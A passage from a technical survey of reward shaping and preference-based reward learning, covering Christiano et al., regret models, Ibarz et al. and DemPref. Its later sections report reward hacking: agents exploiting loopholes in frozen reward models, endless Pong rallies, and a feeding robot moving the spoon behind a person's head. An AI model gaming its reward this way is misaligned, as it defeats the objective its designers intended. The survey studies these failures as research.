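The agent now gains 0.5 × 10 = 5 on the way out and loses 5 on the way back.

Many current agents store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, which makes the timing harder to get right. If a program updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old potential of the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both gives a valid bonus for a fixed potential, but the reward then changes at every update, and the theorem doesn't establish how learning will behave. For this reason, Bahrpeyma does not endorse the guarantee claimed in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, which recalculates stored rewards in this way.

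*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* offers an alternative to potentials for bonuses that depend on actions. According to Bahrpeyma, it uses the agent's value estimates to correct the bonus at each step so that worse actions can't rank above the best ones. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy. The method was designed for bonuses that encourage exploration, not for human advice.

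Bahrpeyma's count of methods that revise an added reward during training has 21 entries, and none of them gets its revisions from a live trainer. In the systems he reviews, live feedback replaces the task reward, as in TAMER, or acts directly on the policy, as in COACH.

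## Learning the reward from comparisons: simulated robots and Atari games

DPBA and PIES both start from a task reward that someone has already written, but for some tasks nobody knows how to write one. A backflip is hard to define from a robot's joint angles and speeds, and demonstrating one by steering the joints would be harder still, but almost anyone can say which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced a training method in which such judgements replace both the task reward and any shaping bonus.

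Having a person score every step would take far too long for an agent that needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people about a small sample of the agent's behaviour and fitted a reward model to their answers. The model then supplied the reward for everything else the agent did.

### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more predicted reward.
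2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, marks the pair as a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The program refits the reward model, a neural network, to the answers collected so far.

The reward model gives a number to each time step, but the person judges whole clips. Christiano and colleagues connected the two with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

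P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over the first and second clips. If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is 0.73. The difference between two chess players' ratings is used in a similar way to estimate each player's chance of winning.

The program adjusts the reward model to reduce a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, and the program discards "can't tell" answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never rises above 0.95.

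The prediction depends only on the difference between the sums. Sums of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so adding the same number to the reward for every step leaves the predictions unchanged if the clips are equally long. But that number can determine whether an agent tries to finish a task or prolong it. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero and removed early endings. A robot that fell over received a penalty instead of ending the episode, and the Atari agents received no signal that a game was over. They said they removed early endings because these reveal information about the task. Doing so also removed the incentive to shorten or prolong an episode, much as Knox and Stone had done by making their grid task continuing.

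The program trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers. It showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, and used the average prediction as the agent's reward.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. Contractors read a short description of each task and then compared clips, taking three to five seconds per pair. For comparison with these human answers, a program also produced synthetic ones by always choosing the clip with more true reward.

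On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed almost as well as agents given the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better than those agents. Human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task. However, each result with human answers came from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the eight tasks.

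The seven Atari games were harder, and people answered 5,500 comparisons for each. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 time steps, for a total of 275,000 steps per game, or about 0.6% of the 50 million the agent played. With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert, they learned more slowly but eventually came close to it, while on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but didn't catch up. In most games, agents trained on human answers did as well as those trained on the same number of synthetic answers or slightly worse, and often did about as well as those trained on 40% fewer synthetic answers. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

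These tests measured how well people could pass on a criterion they had been given. Contractors judging Hopper, a one-legged robot, had instructions to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right and to use its height as a tiebreaker. These instructions therefore already defined success, in words rather than code.

The backflip is closer to the method's intended use because no reward for it existed. After the researchers answered 900 comparisons in under an hour, Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat. With 800 comparisons, another simulated robot learned to run on one leg. With about 1,300, an agent in the racing game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars much of the time, although changes in the background disrupted this. Christiano and colleagues could judge these behaviours only by watching them, so they published videos instead of scores.

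### When comparisons work as shaping

In two tasks, agents trained on people's answers did better than agents trained on synthetic answers. One was Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where the reward includes a hand-written bonus for staying upright. The contractors' instructions made standing upright the first priority, ahead of speed, and this turned out to be more useful shaping than the hand-written bonus.

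The other was Enduro, in which the agent should overtake other cars. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes, so it seldom receives any reward. Synthetic answers have the same weakness, because two clips without overtaking usually count as a tie. People tended to prefer whichever clip showed more progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers scored about as well as DQN and beat an agent trained on the true reward with a comparable algorithm.

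Fitting the reward model can also produce shaping by itself. Because the model is fitted to choices between whole clips, it tends to assign some reward to behaviour that usually comes just before success. Christiano and colleagues suggest this as one reason 1,400 synthetic comparisons worked better than the true reward.

This shaping is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, because the comparisons also define the objective. If people preferred cars that approached others but never passed them, more training would make the agent better at approaching.

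### Removing parts of the method

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time, using synthetic answers. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

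The synthetic answers contained no mistakes, so human error can't explain this failure. The early clips showed only unskilled play, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the comparisons hadn't covered. In the full method, the agent would have produced clips of the endless rallies, and someone could have preferred clips in which it scored. Reward hacking is therefore easier to correct while people are still comparing clips.

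Choosing the pairs of clips on which the reward models' predictions differed helped in some tasks but did worse than choosing pairs at random in others. In the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting numerical scores for the clips, but neither was consistently better in the Atari games. Single frames were much less informative than clips. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame, so Christiano and colleagues chose clips just long enough that people didn't spend most of their time working out what was happening.

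Short clips also made the method affordable. It used about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that had people rank complete runs, but less than ten times as much human time. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), combined comparisons with demonstrations. Developers of language models later applied comparisons to text.

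### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

The Bradley–Terry formula needs a score for each clip, and Christiano and colleagues used the sum of the rewards inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge clips by something other than this sum. In one of their examples, the first clip ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't yet hit, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's total reward, so the formula predicts a preference for the first, but most people would prefer the second.

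Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. If V\*(s) is the return of the best policy from state s, and actions have predictable results, then

regret = V\*(first state) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(last state)]

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal three steps away. In one clip, the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away from it. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the original formula gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The first has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0, and the second has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4. Using negative regret as the score raises the first clip's probability to 0.98.

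When actions have random results, Knox and colleagues add up V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a) over the clip, where Q\* is the Q-value under the best policy. This removes the effect of luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins a large reward.

Preferences that depend only on summed reward can also leave out information that an agent needs. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a gamble has equal chances of gaining 11 and losing 10. The gamble averages 0.5, so the agent should take it. If the possible gain is 9 instead, the gamble averages −0.5 and the agent should avoid it. Someone who always prefers the clip with more reward ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so no number of these answers can show whether the agent should gamble. Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited answers, regret-based preferences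 always identify the best policies.

To find out how people choose, they taught online workers a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination paid 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move had a small cost. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people:

| Model of people's choices | Average loss on new answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
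| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicts people's answers better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicts them well. These losses mean that the summed-reward model typically assigns a probability of about 0.54 to the answer a person actually gave, and the regret model about 0.57, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from the same answers. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did, although the regret model usually scored slightly higher. In this game, the regret model's main advantage was needing fewer human answers, but it required more computation because the program has to estimate the best possible return under each reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues also collected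 a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the summed-reward model's results, after it had done worse than random behaviour without them.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the 2017 method worked so well even if people judge regret. When preferences follow regret but the program assumes they follow summed reward, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage, Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s), which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for worse ones. The program then uses that function as a reward.

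If the fit is perfect, this mistake is harmless and even helpful, because the optimal advantage equals the task reward plus the bonus from an ideal potential, which is the optimal value of each state. In the four-cell corridor, that sum was 0 for each forward step and −0.17 for a step back from the second cell.

An imperfect fit can bring back the problem of positive circuits. Suppose the fitted function is 0.2 too high everywhere, an error that comparisons between equally long clips can't reveal. A forward step now earns 0.2, and a step back from the second cell earns 0.03. With γ = 0.9, walking to the goal earns a discounted total of 0.54, while pacing forever between the first two cells earns 1.19.

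Knox and colleagues compared this use of the fitted function with a simpler one, in which the agent takes the action with the highest value and doesn't add up values over time. TAMER uses predicted approval this way. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids. In 73 of those 75, the better approach could be predicted from the best loop under the fitted function. The agent that added up rewards always tried to finish if every loop had a negative total, but never did if some loop had a positive one.

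Knox and colleagues reduced the error by including clips that continue after the episode ends, with no further reward. This moved the highest value in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. A program that followed the regret model exactly generated the preferences in these experiments, so the results show what would happen if people judged by regret, but the experiments did not test whether people do.

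*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) uses the regret model to avoid learning a reward. It replaces the advantage with the log-probability that the policy assigns to an action, and so trains the policy directly on the comparisons. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on this method and criticises the assumption that people compare summed rewards.

### Other models of human choice

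A person can judge regret accurately only if they know what the best policy would do, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people with less expertise are less likely to know this. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Marklund and Van Roy propose a different model that scores a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward inside the clip plus the reward the person expects afterwards. They show that an agent can infer the person's goals even if those expectations are wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) also uses this model.

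The two models can disagree when clips start in different places. Suppose each step gives a reward of -1, and the person expects the agent to take the shortest route after the clip. In clip A, the agent starts one step from the goal and moves one step farther away. In clip B, it starts five steps away and moves one step closer.

| Model | Score of clip A | Score of clip B | Preferred clip |
|---|---|---|---|
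| Summed reward | −1 | −1 | Neither |
| Negative regret | −2 | 0 | B |
| Bootstrapped return | −3 | −5 | A |

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, repeat the objection that people may not know the best policy. In their model, a person only has to estimate how well the agent they are watching will do next. The modelled person scores a clip by adding its discounted reward to a rough estimate of the Q-value at its end. For a clip of L steps, that estimate has a weight of γᴸ⁻¹, which with γ = 0.99 is 0.79 for 25 steps and 0.14 for 200. Longer clips therefore reduce the effect of a poor guess, but they take more effort to judge. Assmus and colleagues found that clips could be too long as well as too short. Their algorithm, which needs no reward model, beat three others in most of their tests, but those results don't establish that people choose as the model assumes.

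In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to bring people's choices closer to a given preference model, rather than look for a model that fits people better. In the delivery game, they showed one group each clip's summed reward and another group its regret, with about 40 people in each. Each group's choices shifted towards the measure it was shown. Showing these values requires already knowing the true reward, so they also tried training people to judge by one of the two measures, with ten people per group. This also worked, but in a different game only the training in summed reward still had a measurable effect on people's choices.

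The simplest change was to the wording of the question, tested with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards summed reward (p < 0.05), while asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had given their contractors an instruction much like the first question, telling them to judge only events they saw in the clip. The contractors' answers may therefore have been closer to summed reward than those of people not given that instruction.

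The study also supports the regret model. In the new game, untrained people's choices fitted the regret model better than the choices of people trained in summed reward fitted the summed-reward model. When people learned to judge by summed reward in the original game, the program learned worse reward functions from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that summed-reward preferences leave out. They did not test bootstrapped return. The evidence therefore favours models that account for where a clip leads, but it doesn't settle which of them describes people best.

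### How many comparisons are enough

The amount of human feedback needed depends on the task and the agent's prior knowledge. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) had five volunteers answer 400 comparisons while a simulated robot learned to open a window. A system that combined the comparisons with a hand-written reward learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, a 2021 method without that reward, so hand-written rewards can still save human time. But the volunteers saw each clip's total reward on screen, and results from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest this could have influenced their choices.

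Much recent work tries to choose more informative pairs of clips. *SENIOR* (2025) lists methods that pick pairs on which reward models disagree, pairs whose outcome is most uncertain, or clips that resemble the agent's current behaviour. However, a model may be uncertain about two clips because they look alike, in which case a person can't choose between them either. *DAPPER* (2025) addresses this by also predicting whether people will be able to tell the clips apart. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose informative pairs in batches, so several people can answer at once. They prove guarantees for their method and report that, with a small number of comparisons, its results are competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning.

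Other methods need fewer human comparisons because they use earlier data, such as recorded demonstrations or a reward model from similar tasks. *UBP2* (2026) learns both the reward and a model of the environment without such data, so it is a stricter test of how much the comparisons contribute.

Counting answers can also be misleading because some kinds take longer to give than others, so *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compared methods by the time people spent. After 20 minutes of feedback, agents trained on comparisons did considerably better than an agent trained on sparse labels. But comparisons alone had no obvious effect on safety, and after 40 minutes only the method that also used people's justifications stood out as safer. Someone who only chooses between two clips doesn't explain whether they rejected one because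 it was dangerous or because it was slow.

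## Demonstrations and comparisons together: Atari games and robots

A person comparing clips can judge only what the agent has already done. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that an untrained agent almost never earns any, so most pairs of clips are ties. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Borja Ibarz, Jan Leike and colleagues, adds demonstrations to get the agent to parts of the game where its clips are worth comparing. Demonstrations also save time, because comparisons supply only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human work.

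Brys and colleagues had used demonstrations to help an agent find an existing task reward. Ibarz and colleagues gave their agent no task reward, so the comparisons also had to define success.

### A learner that keeps its demonstrations

The agent learns with DQfD, which Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. DQfD trains a deep Q-network on recorded human play before the agent starts playing. Ordinary Q-learning updates are not enough. A recording covers only the actions the player took, so the network's values for all other actions are guesses. Each update uses the highest Q-value in the next state, so the highest guesses spread to earlier states.

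Hester and colleagues therefore added a margin loss:

loss = max over a of [Q(s,a) + m(a)] − Q(s,a_E)

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and the margin m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other action. Suppose the demonstrator's action has a Q-value of 1.0 and two alternatives have 0.7 and 0.1. With the margins added, the three values are 1.0, 1.5 and 0.9, so the loss is 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5. The loss falls to zero once the Q-value of the demonstrator's action is at least 0.8 higher than that of every alternative.

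Training also reduces the Q-learning error over one step and over ten steps, which keeps the values of successive states consistent. A fourth loss term penalises large network weights. When the agent starts to play, it stores its own steps in the same buffer as the demonstrations. Once the buffer is full, new steps overwrite the agent's oldest ones but never the demonstrations, to which the margin loss still applies.

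A person played each of 42 Atari games three to twelve times to provide demonstrations. In 41 games, DQfD scored higher over the first million steps than a similar learner without demonstrations, and that learner took 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat its best demonstration in 14 games, while pure imitation fell short of the demonstrator in every game. Hester and colleagues also tried removing the margin loss or the ten-step error in two games, and either change made the agent worse.

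Unlike potential-based shaping, the margin loss is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. If the demonstrator chose a poor action, the loss keeps pushing that action's Q-value above those of better actions, however much the agent learns from its own play.

### Nine games without a score

Hester and colleagues' agents learned from the game's score. Ibarz and colleagues blanked out the score and used a reward model instead. Training went as follows:

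1. The network trains on the demonstrations alone and then plays.
2. An annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from this early play, each about 1.7 seconds long.
3. In some experiments, a program pairs each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as better. This adds 1,000 comparisons without any human work.
4. The reward model trains on all the comparisons, with the formula that Christiano and colleagues used. The network then trains on the demonstrations again, this time with predicted rewards.
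5. The agent plays 50 million steps, while the annotator compares new clips and the program keeps refitting the reward model.

The program recalculates the reward of a stored step each time the agent learns from it, so corrections to the reward model also apply to old experience.

Six of the nine games had appeared in Christiano and colleagues' study. Ibarz and colleagues added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are hard to explore. The full budget was 6,800 comparisons, and the smaller budgets were 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons using the hidden score. Contractors made them in separate runs with the two largest budgets.

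These are the average scores with 6,800 synthetic answers and the automatic comparisons from step 3:

| Game | Demonstrator | Demonstrations and comparisons | DQfD with the game's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
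| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agents in the last column received a reward on every step, while the comparisons covered less than 1% of the steps. Even so, the agents trained with comparisons scored higher in Pong and Private Eye.

The agent scored low in Seaquest partly because Ibarz and colleagues had hidden the end of each game from it and substituted a small penalty. The player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, but the agent never learned to surface. It could more than make up for the penalty by staying underwater and shooting enemies for longer.

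### What each input contributed

Ibarz and colleagues report that combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone in every game except Private Eye. In six games, it did so at every number of comparisons they tested. (In their abstract they give seven games, the number they report elsewhere for about 1,000 comparisons.) In Private Eye, adding comparisons made the agent perform much worse than imitation alone, unless the program also generated comparisons automatically from the demonstrations.

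Demonstrations mattered most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and the smallest budget beat one with the full budget and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, was enough for a clear improvement, and half worked about as well as all of them.

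In Enduro, where the demonstrator played badly, agents did better without demonstrations. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the margin loss during training, the Enduro agent improved, but agents in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye got worse. The automatic comparisons had similarly mixed effects, helping in the three games that are hard to explore but hurting in Breakout, where the demonstrator never used the strong tactic of sending the ball behind the wall.

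Annotators made 750 comparisons an hour, so the full set of comparisons takes about nine hours. The demonstrations lasted 12 to 84 minutes per game and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

### Human and synthetic answers

The contractors' answers worked better than synthetic ones only in BeamRider. Results were similar in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

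In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward model learned this preference, and agents sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave them an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. The contractors also got 5% to 10% of their answers wrong. Tests with artificial errors showed that this error rate does little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

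Ibarz and colleagues expected people to help with exploration by preferring clips in which the agent headed somewhere promising. The contractors did prefer such clips, but the resulting rewards led agents to repeat the same behaviour. Similar preferences had helped the Enduro agent in the 2017 study. Each setting with human answers had only one run, so some differences between games may be due to chance.

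### Reward hacking with a frozen model

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a finished reward model could be used to train an agent without further comparisons. They took the model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In no game did the new agent do significantly better than the original one. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, because it exploited loopholes in the learned reward that kept the predicted reward rising while the actual score fell sharply.

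The learned rewards matched the game's score more closely over 1,000 steps than over 25, so their timing was imprecise. Ibarz and colleagues think an agent can exploit this. Rewards are also harder to learn in games like Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because many comparisons end in a tie.

When the comparisons continued throughout training, performance sometimes dropped temporarily, but the researchers found no persistent reward hacking. Continued comparisons can correct loopholes, as the 2017 Pong experiment had suggested, but people have to stay available to make them. The contractors answered a batch about every six hours, so a full run would take roughly ten days.

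### A robot's first guess about the reward

Millions of steps are impractical on a physical robot. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) made the problem smaller by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features supplied by the designer, so the robot has to learn only the weights. For a robot arm, the features were the gripper's distance from the goal, its height above the table and its distance from an obstacle.

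Their method, DemPref, assigns a probability to each possible set of weights w. A demonstration whose features add up to Φ changes these probabilities according to

P(w | demonstration) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·Φ)

The rationality β expresses how reliably the demonstrator achieves a high reward. At β = 0, the demonstration has no effect. After the demonstration, the robot asks the person to compare trajectories. It multiplies the probability of each set of reward weights by the chance that someone with those weights would give the observed answer. The Bradley–Terry formula gives this chance.

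Suppose the only candidate reward weights are (1,0), which rewards only the first feature, and (0,1), which rewards only the second. Each starts with a probability of 0.5. A demonstration has features (0.8, 0.6), and β = 2. The person then prefers a trajectory with 0.5 less of the first feature and 0.5 more of the second than the alternative.

| | Weights (1,0) | Weights (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor from the demonstration | exp(1.6) = 4.95 | exp(1.2) = 3.32 |
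| Probability after the demonstration | 0.599 | 0.401 |
| Chance of the person's answer | 0.378 | 0.622 |
| Probability after the comparison | 0.475 | 0.525 |

The demonstration favours the first candidate by 1.49 to 1, but a single comparison reverses the order. An exact calculation would divide each factor in the first row by a total over all possible trajectories, which can differ between candidates. The example assumes these totals are equal, and Palan and colleagues' formula also omits them.

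Palan and colleagues simulated driving, a lunar lander and a robot arm. A robot that had seen one demonstration learned as much from 10 comparisons as a robot without demonstrations learned from 30 in driving, 35 with the lander and 20 with the arm. For the arm, three demonstrations worked worse than one, which they attribute to the lower quality of demonstrations in that task.

Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch robot, whose arm has seven joints, to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used both inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, steering the arm with a keyboard. After watching the trained robots in a changed layout, they rated DemPref's robot better at the task and said they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for each).

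With simulated teachers, the two systems had learned about equally well from these amounts of input, so the difference probably arose because a robot arm is hard to steer with a keyboard, which many participants complained about. Some robots trained with inverse reinforcement learning put so much weight on avoiding the block that they didn't move toward the goal when the block was closer. Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use, and several disliked waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

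### Questions that people can answer

One participant had found the pairs of trajectories hard to judge. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, traced this problem to how the robot chose its questions. The robot looked for pairs in which either answer seemed equally likely, so even two identical trajectories would qualify.

They replaced the rule with information gain:

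information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's expected uncertainty when answering

Suppose the robot considers two sets of weights equally likely. If a person with either set would choose at random, the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the person's own uncertainty are both 1 bit, so the question provides no information. If the two sets always lead to opposite answers, the robot's uncertainty is still 1 bit but the person's is zero, so the question provides 1 bit. The robot can also subtract a penalty for the person's time and stop asking when no question provides enough information to outweigh it.

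Bıyık and colleagues argue that the robot should collect demonstrations before it asks questions, because it can then ask about whatever remains unclear. Their proof that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse is sound for a single question. For a series of questions, the proof also requires that choosing the best next question each time produces the best series, which they acknowledge is not guaranteed. In their simulations, starting with the demonstration gave a small but consistent advantage.

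In the user studies, 15 people answered questions about simulated driving and tossing, and 12 answered questions about the Fetch robot. Each person saw 15 questions of each kind per task, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In driving and tossing, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions (p < 0.05). The researchers did not test this preference on the Fetch robot.

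### Accurate predictions from the wrong reward

With DemPref, a designer still chooses the reward features. A neural network can instead learn the reward from raw measurements, but it may then rely on measurements that merely correlate with success. Tien, He and colleagues studied this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. For each task, they fitted a reward model to 52,326 synthetic comparisons and trained a policy on the learned reward.

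| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Tien and colleagues call this failure reward misidentification. The model predicts comparisons well, but a policy that maximises its reward performs badly. In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one, so the reinforcement learning did not cause the failure.

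The feeding robot shows how this can happen. In almost all the recorded behaviour, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a reward for reducing the distance to the mouth ranks the recordings much like a reward for moving the spoon as far back as possible. The model learned the second reward, which led the robot to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the data.

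Removing irrelevant measurements greatly helped the reaching robot. It did not help with feeding, because the misleading measurement was the spoon's position, which the task needs. In one feeding experiment, success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model had no information about the food, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. Random errors in the comparisons lowered performance while the reward model's accuracy stayed high, so a designer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

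These models resemble Ibarz and colleagues' frozen ones, because Tien and colleagues collected all the comparisons before training the policy. They tried penalising behaviour that differed from the recordings, but the robot exploited the penalty too and performed even worse. They consider asking for more comparisons during training a promising remedy but explored it only briefly. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies the same problem for comparisons collected in advance. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), people also give reasons for their choices.

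### Fitting both inputs at once

DemPref and the Atari system use demonstrations first and comparisons later. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, warn that a neural network trained in this order may forget what only the demonstrations contained. Their method, LEOPARD, fits one reward model to both inputs throughout training. It treats a demonstration as the winner of a contest against everything the agent has done:

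P(demonstration wins) = exp(βR_demo) / (exp(βR_demo) + sum of exp(βR) over the agent's trajectories)

If β = 1 and the predicted rewards are 2 for a demonstration and 1 and 0 for two agent trajectories, this probability is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.67. Training raises it by increasing the demonstration's predicted reward relative to the others. LEOPARD can also use rankings among the demonstrations, as well as recordings of what not to do, which it ranks below the agent's behaviour. For instance, a recording of a spoon behind someone's head would directly contradict the feeding robot's mistaken reward.

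Brown and colleagues report that LEOPARD beat both a method that trained on demonstrations first and another that combined demonstrations and preferences, and that mixing kinds of feedback often helped. However, LEOPARD assumes that demonstrations are better than the agent's behaviour, both present and future. This assumption fails once an agent outperforms its demonstrator, as the agents in Enduro and Pong did. Ibarz and colleagues' automatic comparisons carried less of this risk because they used only clips from the agent's earliest play.

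More recently, *Residual Reward Models* starts with a hand-written reward and learns a correction to it from comparisons, much as DemPref corrects its initial estimate. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) creates comparisons from recordings of real robots by pairing a successful attempt with a failed one and marking the success as better. No one has to compare clips, but these pairs can't express a preference between two successful attempts, such as a gentle one and a rough one.

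Brown and colleagues used programs to generate all their demonstrations and comparisons. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most robotics research on learning from preferences likewise uses answers computed from a known reward, because human answers cost too much. Experiments with computed answers can't reveal errors like the one in Pong, where the agent dropped the ball because contractors had valued hitting it more than scoring.

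## Real robots trained from demonstrations and a success signal

In simulation, a program can compute an exact reward from the position of every object. A physical robot has only its cameras and other sensors, which makes a shaped reward harder to write. With only a sparse reward, the robot may have to practise for far too long before it first succeeds, and each failed attempt takes time and may break something. Several groups have therefore given robots demonstrations and a simple success signal.

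### Inserting plugs with and without a shaped reward

In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) compared this approach directly with a shaped reward. A simulated robot arm had to push a peg into a hole, a drive into a computer case, a plastic clip into its housing and a flexible cable into a socket. The sparse reward was 10 when the object came within a small tolerance of its final position, and 0 otherwise.

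A shaped reward for insertion is hard to design because the plug has to go through the opening. Suppose the goal is at the bottom of a socket 4 cm deep. A plug pressed against the socket's outer wall, level with the goal and 2 cm to one side, is closer to the goal than a plug at the opening. When Vecerik and colleagues rewarded the robot simply for getting closer, it got stuck outside the socket and never explored around the opening.

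Their hand-tuned reward splits the task into two phases. Before the plug reaches the opening, the remaining distance is the distance to the opening plus the depth of the socket, so a plug 3 cm above the opening has 7 cm to go. After that, only the distance to the goal counts. The phase itself also depends on distance. With equal weights in all directions, the plug outside the wall would count as almost inserted, with 2 cm to go. Weighting sideways errors five times as heavily increases those 2 cm to 10, which returns the plug to the first phase. Vecerik and colleagues warn that an engineer has to tune these weights very carefully.

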